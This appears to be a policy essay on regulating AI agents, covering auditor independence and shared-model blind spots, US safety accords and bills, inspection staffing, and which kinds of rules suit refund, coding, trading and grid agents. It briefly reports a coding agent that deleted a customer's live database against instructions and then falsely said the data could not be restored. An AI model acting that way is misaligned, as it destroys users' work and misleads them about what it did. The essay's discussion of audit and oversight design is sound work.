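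| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal: who controls the auditor | The agent or its own team reviews itself | A second team with the same bosses | An outside firm that the bank hires and pays | A firm that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access |
| Substrate: what technology the auditor shares with the agent | Same model family, tools and safeguards | A different version, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | A different model family, supplier and tools | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data |
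| Evidence: who could have altered the records | The agent itself | The supplier or the firm hosting the agent | Nobody, once an outside witness has logged them | Nobody, even as the system created them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by the regulator would score 0 if it relied on the bank's own model and the agent's account of itself.

An auditing tool built on the agent's own model will probably repeat the agent's mistakes, a problem that the substrate scale covers and ordinary audit rules do not. If the agent and the auditor each miss a share p of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 10%, both miss 1% of faults if their errors are independent, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if they always fail together.

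Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that when an auditing tool uses the same model family as the agent, 90% of its misses have causes that it shares with the agent. The tool then catches 9.9% of the faults the agent missed, and a hundred more copies would raise this only to 10%. If an internal team reports 60% of what the tool finds, the audit reveals 5.9% of the faults the agent missed. It also misses every fault that somebody could hide by editing the logs. In the same analysis, an audit by an outside firm that uses the bank's model family reveals 8.9% of faults in the worst case. An in-house audit that uses different technology and tamper-proof records reveals 51.6%.

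The researchers chose the values behind these percentages and didn't measure any real audits. With other plausible values, the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out what human auditors find for themselves, and a person who rereads 1,000 complaints shares no software with the agent. The limit on what extra copies can add assumes that some faults defeat every copy, which nobody has yet measured for audits. Still, the ranking makes sense, and it should worry a regulator that checks only who pays the auditor.

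Using another supplier's model helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that provided about as much information as two independent judges. For the most important checks, they recommend ordinary software with fixed rules. In the bank's case, a simple program could compare every refund with the matching charge. They also want a named person to sign the audit opinion, and would treat an auditor that won't disclose its model as if it shared much of the agent's technology.

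Their grade of 3 for control looks too generous for the "notified bodies" that certify some products under the EU's AI Act, because the supplier chooses its notified body and pays the fee. Grade 2 fits better, given how certifiers behaved before the Grenfell fire.

### Access, payment and liability

An auditor of the refund agent needs to draw its own sample of complaints, run its own tests on the live version, and question the people who maintain the agent. It also needs the right to report what it finds, a right METR lacked when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. British law goes further by requiring auditors of financial firms' accounts to tell the regulator about certain serious problems, and the firm can't sue them for breach of confidence if they do so in good faith.

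The FCA can already reduce an auditor's dependence on its client by ordering a "skilled person" review, in which an outside expert investigates a firm at the firm's expense. The firm may propose the expert, subject to the FCA's approval, or the FCA may appoint one itself. If the FCA also appointed the experts for routine audits of AI agents, auditors would have less reason to please the banks, but the FCA would need staff who could tell good auditors from bad ones.

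Liability gives an auditor another reason to be careful. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors generally owe no duty of care to individual investors who rely on the accounts. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused would probably find it at least as hard to sue the agent's auditor. Making auditors liable for every such loss would go too far, because one missed fault could affect 24,000 people and no small firm could insure against that. Capped liability to the bank would be easier to insure and, combined with the threat of losing FCA approval, would still punish carelessness.

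### Auditors and bills in the United States

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

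The AI labs agreed on dates in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have its independent board members meet by then to review compliance. The controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post).

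The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards exist, and each company will write its own standards. Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. Because the companies hire them, they can score no higher than 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. Such auditors are better than none, particularly if they publish what they find, but they will have no power to stop a dangerous model they find.

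*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous AI models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and all three would leave stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would formalise the administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

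MONITOR most resembles the offshore safety-case regime. A licence before release would not catch problems that appear while a company is still training a model or using it internally. SAFE AI's resident evaluators might catch them, although most of that bill would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three bills is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor, including one that would require outside audits.

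The Accord and the three proposals are aimed mainly at developers. A developer could satisfy all of them while a bank using its model refused thousands of valid refund requests, so a financial regulator would still have to inspect the bank.

### Enough people with the right skills

Schuett and colleagues argue for broad principles on the assumption that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's methods are adequate. They also call on governments to urgently build up regulators' capacity. Before the Pike River mine disaster, New Zealand's government had adopted a broad law but let its regulator's capacity shrink.

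Inspecting agents regularly would require a large staff. Suppose 1,000 British financial firms use agents to make decisions about customers. Inspecting one firm might take two people ten days each, plus 22 person-days to review 1,000 cases at ten minutes each, for a total of 42 person-days. If each inspector works 200 days a year, inspecting every firm annually would require 210 inspectors. With 40 inspectors, the FCA would reach each firm about once every five years. If developers updated their models every two months, the models would change about 30 times between visits.

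AI could do some of this work. An inspector's software could send thousands of test complaints overnight and pick out the strangest answers for people to read. But it would need to run on a different model from the bank's, so the FCA would have to know which models the firms it regulates use and keep tools from several suppliers. People would still have to judge the disputed cases.

Hiring AI specialists will be difficult because AI companies can pay more. Keeping them in one team would help. New Zealand spread its mining inspectors among generalists, and one inspector told a review that each of his four managers in 11 years had assumed mining was "no different from anything else". A central team of AI specialists could work for several regulators. For each inspection, they would join staff who know the relevant law, such as the rules on refunds or insurance. Neither group could do the job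 alone, since a specialist in language models may not know when a bank owes someone money.

Regulated firms could pay for these inspectors. If each inspector cost £100,000 a year, 210 would cost £21 million, or £21,000 per firm. A large bank could easily afford that, but it might cancel out a small lender's savings from using an agent. Charging by the number of decisions an agent makes would be fairer. New Zealand's mining companies once funded almost all of their inspectorate through levies, and some complained about the cost.

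## Matching the type of rule to the deployment

An inspector can test a £500 payment limit in an afternoon but might need weeks to judge whether a bank has planned properly for its agent's mistakes. The best kind of rule therefore depends partly on what the regulator has the resources to check. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) develops this idea into a framework for choosing between rules.

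### Measuring results and comparing firms

Process rules apply when a company plans its work, prescriptive rules when it carries the work out, and outcome-based rules when the results appear. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice among them depends on how much it costs the government to measure results and how alike the regulated firms are. Firms count as alike only if they work in similar ways and their technology stays much the same over time.

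| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ, or their technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Outcome-based or prescriptive rules can work, but outcome-based rules usually cost firms less | Outcome-based rules |
| Results are expensive or impossible to measure | Prescriptive rules | Process rules |

American meat plants belong in the bottom right of the table. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which can't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests can detect them, but plants sometimes have to ship meat before the results arrive. The plants also vary too much for one set of instructions to suit them all. So in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required each plant to work out where contamination could occur, set a limit at each of those points and record its checks.

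Salmonella later fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Yet when officials examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations at 44, nearly always because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The figures only compare the years before and after the rule, so the rule may have helped even though plants followed it badly, or something else may have reduced the bacteria.

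Process rules can also discourage planning if the regulator enforces only the plans that firms choose to write. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, planning has a 10% chance of revealing a way to save $1 million, so it is worth $100,000 to the company on average. If planning also has a 10% chance of revealing a measure that helps only the public, and the regulator would make the company spend $2 million on it, then planning loses the company $100,000 on average, and the company prefers not to plan.

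A regulator can let firms choose whether to carry out their plans only where carrying them out also benefits the firms. Massachusetts required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans. About 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some projects anyway, and using less of a chemical often saves money. A bank that finds its refund agent underpaying customers loses money by fixing the problem, so the FCA would have to require banks both to look for such problems and to fix them.

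AI agents can have traits from both columns of the table. Forty lenders may buy the same refund agent from one integrator, which makes their deployments very alike, but the model inside the agent may change every two months. A rule about how to instruct or train the model would soon be out of date, while a rule that every payment must pass through a gateway with its own limit would last much longer because it doesn't depend on the model.

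### Why outcome-based rules struggle with rare disasters

The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), written by a committee that included Coglianese, also separates rules that target the final harm from those that target one step leading to it, such as the engine-power rule for aircraft. Its chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* contrasts American safety standards for car brakes and lights, which each address one cause of deaths, with the fuel economy standard, which sets an average for all the cars a manufacturer sells.

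An outcome-based rule that targets the final harm works badly when that harm is a rare disaster. Suppose one chemical plant has a 1 in 100 chance of exploding each year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Over ten years, the first has about a 90% chance of never exploding and the second about a 99% chance. A regulator that counted explosions would usually see no difference between them.

The threat of paying for the damage may not make the first plant safer either. The Transportation Research Board notes that even if the firm could afford to pay, the law may cap its liability, as it does for nuclear accidents and oil spills, and managers may expect to have left before an accident happens.

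A regulator can instead set a limit on an earlier step, if it can measure that step and the step leads to the harm. American limits on mercury from power plants meet both conditions. Instruments can measure mercury in the exhaust gases, and power plants produce a large share of the mercury in the environment. Industrial disasters are harder to govern this way because many combinations of small failures can cause one.

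The report warns of a "streetlight effect", in which supervisors measure what is easy to measure rather than what matters. The supervisor of an agent that controls a power grid could easily count how often the agent goes offline, but that might have little to do with the risk of a blackout. Near misses are more informative, but the committee thought they might be too loosely connected to disasters to support an enforceable limit. A legal limit on near misses would also give firms a reason to stop recording them.

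Regulators therefore combine rules, even for one piece of equipment. American pipeline companies must protect steel pipes from corrosion with a weak electric current, a well-understood remedy that works almost everywhere. The regulator supplies a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets the company choose the steel and its thickness. The risk that somebody will dig into a pipe depends on where it runs, so each company must write its own prevention programme and join a national call-before-you-dig scheme. Coglianese and Lazer likewise suggest applying their framework to each part of a problem separately.

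Neither framework is based on much evidence about which rules work best. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the report's last chapter, concedes that claims about the advantages of each type are too often anecdotal.

### What AI agents add

The rules that suit an AI agent also depend on whether anyone can undo its actions, how fast harm builds up, whether many agents can fail together, and who controls the model.

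In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he told it to change nothing. It also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. A regulator can rely more on checking results afterwards when a firm keeps working backups or, in the bank's case, a record of every refused claim, but backups don't help if an agent publishes customers' medical records.

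The harm an agent does before anyone intervenes is roughly the rate of loss multiplied by the time it takes to notice the problem and stop the agent. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 5% of 50,000 valid claims a month, and the average claim is £60. Customers would then lose £150,000 a month, or about £3.50 a minute. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute. Checking a monthly sample would reveal the refund problem while the bank could still easily repay everyone, but only an automatic limit could have stopped Knight's program in time.

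Failures that happen together can ruin an insurer, and they can also make a rule inadequate even when every firm obeys it. Ten regional grid companies might each have only a 1% chance of a major failure in any year, yet all fail at once because they use the same model. A limit on each company's failures doesn't account for whether the companies are likely to fail together.

A very strict limit could even make firms more alike. The Transportation Research Board reports that when American regulators cut the permitted level of one exhaust pollutant by nearly 90% in 2007, most engine makers had only one available way to comply. Similarly, if only one developer's model could meet the FCA's target for refunds, every bank would have to use it.

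Whether a firm controls the model matters most for process rules. A small lender that rents an agent may know no more about the model than the FCA does, so the lender's risk plan will probably repeat what the integrator told it. The regulator should place duties about the model on the developer or integrator instead. The lender can still answer for what it does control, such as the agent's permissions and the staff who check the agent's work.

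### Rules for four deployments

These recommendations are inferences from the two frameworks and from experience in finance and industrial safety, not the results of trials with agents.

| Deployment | Recommended mix | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | An outcome-based limit on wrong decisions, checked each month on a reviewed sample; property-based limits on payments; a duty of fairness for cases the limit misses | Reviewers can judge most refunds, losses build slowly, and the bank can repay customers | If the agent began deciding on mortgages, a wrong refusal could cost someone a home, so the bank should need approval before launch |
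| Coding agent with access to live systems | Prescribed backups and separate passwords for live systems; human approval for deletions and security changes; a process rule for testing; outcome-based limits on outages | Some mistakes take a minute to undo, but nobody can undo a data leak, and a fault may stay hidden for months | Fewer approvals if the company can automatically reverse every change and the agent can't reach personal data; more if many other companies depend on the software |
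| Trading agent | Prescribed limits on orders, holdings and losses, enforced by separate software; a stop control; a principle against market abuse; stress tests across firms | Losses can build within seconds, and the firm usually can't cancel completed trades | Reviews after the event may be enough for small, slow trades; large firms that share a model need lower limits |
| Agent controlling a power grid | A safety case that the regulator accepts before use; protective equipment the agent can't override; near-miss reports; outcome-based targets for routine service only | Disasters are rare, can kill people and may spread to other regions | Lighter rules if the agent only advises engineers who have time to check; a new safety review if it gains control of more equipment |

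The coding agent is the hardest of the four to govern by outcome, because the harm may appear long after the mistake. Suppose it introduces a security flaw in March and criminals find the flaw in November. If the developer updates the model every two months, the company will by then be using a model about four versions newer than the one that made the mistake. A regulator would learn little about the current version by counting leaks, and could learn more by planting known flaws in a copy of the company's software and seeing whether the company's tests find them.

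A trading firm can measure its own losses almost instantly, but harm to other investors is much harder to measure. The Citigroup traders profited from the scheme that led to the fine, so a limit on losses would not have stopped them, and the mix therefore includes a principle as well as numerical limits. EU law already requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately, and a firm using an AI agent could meet the same requirement without understanding the model.

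A regulator can prescribe more for the grid than for refunds. Coglianese and colleagues suggest that prescribed designs may be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology works well. Automatic circuit breakers are an example, and they disconnect an overloaded line whatever the agent has decided.

The regulator could also count how often this equipment overrides the agent. The same workshop report describes an agency that rates each firm on warning signs, such as how often a nuclear plant shuts down, and takes more control as the ratings worsen. A grid regulator might likewise bar the agent from operating switches after two bad quarters but still let it advise engineers.

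### What small deployers can manage

When the American pipeline regulator extended its process rules to local gas networks, hundreds of small utilities had to follow them. Many preferred prescriptive rules, complaining that they had too few engineers to design a risk management system. The regulator helped develop SHRIMP, a program the utilities could use to write their plans.

A small lender may also be unable to prove that it meets an outcome-based rule. Suppose it receives 500 complaints a month, half of them valid. Collecting the 1,000 valid complaints needed to test the 2% limit would take four months, and by then the developer would have changed the model twice. Reviewing 30 valid complaints would take only five hours, but even if the review found no mistakes, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

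Lenders that use the same agent could share the work. Forty lenders of this size would have 10,000 valid claims a month between them. Independent reviewers could check 1,000 of these in about 167 hours, or roughly four hours per lender. Each lender would still need to check some of its own cases, because it might have given the agent the wrong refund policy.

Exempting small deployers altogether would be simpler, but firms may rearrange their business to qualify. The Transportation Research Board cites a study in which some smaller companies moved hazardous chemicals off-site to stay below a regulatory threshold and stored some of them unsafely. A lender could similarly divide its complaints between two subsidiaries to keep each below a threshold.

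### Principles first or details first

Schuett and colleagues' case for starting with principles is strongest where nobody yet knows the best method. Their example is a rule requiring developers to train models with human feedback, which was then the usual way to make models refuse harmful requests. They cite later research suggesting that changing how a model internally represents harmful behaviour may work better. A law that required the older method could have discouraged developers from switching.

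However, the proposal covers only developers of the most capable models, and Schuett and colleagues say that most AI systems need a lighter regime. They suggest that officials might even work permanently in developers' offices, which is feasible for a handful of companies but not for thousands of lenders. A small lender told only to treat customers fairly would have to pay for legal advice or wait for guidance, and would have little influence over the model or the regulator's interpretation.

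*Regulating at the Speed of Autonomy* (2026) supports Australia's approach of extending each industry's existing regulation. It argues that detailed laws such as the EU's AI Act can't keep up with technology that changes after deployment. It starts with finance, where the CPS 230 standard has applied since July 2025. Banks, insurers and pension funds must identify their critical operations, decide how much disruption to each they could tolerate, and manage the risks from suppliers. If a bank relies on an agent for one of those operations, it must plan for the agent's failure, whatever model the agent uses.

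This works best for failures that interrupt a service. The paper also discusses Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The scheme estimated debts partly by spreading each person's annual income evenly across the year, although many had earned money in only part of it. The system kept running, so a limit on disruption would not have caught the problem. CPS 230 also covers legal and conduct risks, but in general terms, so catching the error would still have depended on someone questioning the calculation.

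Another of the paper's cases, the bank Westpac, arguably supports precise rules as much as principles. In 2020, Westpac agreed to pay A$1.3 billion for breaking anti-money-laundering law. Its breaches included failing to report more than 19 million international transfers on time, which the regulator could prove by counting them.

Small banks had an extra year to meet some parts of CPS 230, but the extension didn't make it clearer what they had to do. The standard doesn't cover a small online shop that uses an agent. The paper concludes that the Australian model depends on a body that can enforce it across industries, and judges the country's new Office of AI on whether it can do that.

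Writing detailed requirements from the outset would give small deployers the most certainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that it would also make policymakers answerable for whether the rules achieve their purpose. It would spare customers several years of mistakes while firms and regulators work out what a principle means. But detailed rules can be wrong from the start, and they can take years to write, as the missing standards under the AI Act show. A supplier's next update can also make a detailed rule useless to a small lender.

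Experience in other industries doesn't point to one correct order. American pipeline and offshore regulators began with detailed rules and added process rules after serious accidents. The pipeline regulator has since made its process rules more detailed because companies found them ambiguous. British and Norwegian offshore regulators have kept theirs general, fearing that too much instruction would weaken companies' sense of responsibility.

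For agents, it is better to choose the type of rule by how well people understand each control. Engineers already know how to cap payments, restore backups and cut off an agent's access, so regulators can write detailed rules for these. They know much less about making a model treat customers fairly, so fair treatment needs a principle, backed by measured outcomes wherever reviewers can agree on the right answer. Schuett and colleagues allow for this mixture, since they think some requirements, such as what developers must report about their models, can already be specific.

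The FCA could give small lenders certainty by presuming that a lender had complied if it capped each refund at £200, sent larger claims to staff, reviewed 30 refusals a month, and used an agent that had passed the shared test. A lender could use another method after showing that customers did equally well. The presumption would lapse if the integrator changed the agent substantially without repeating the test.

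Such a package could become compulsory in practice, a danger Coglianese and Lazer also see in official guidance. Most lenders would probably choose an approved agent, so one fault could affect all their customers. The FCA should therefore approve agents built on several models and watch how many lenders use each. If an approved agent still made mistakes, lenders that had followed the package would repay their customers but wouldn't face a fine.
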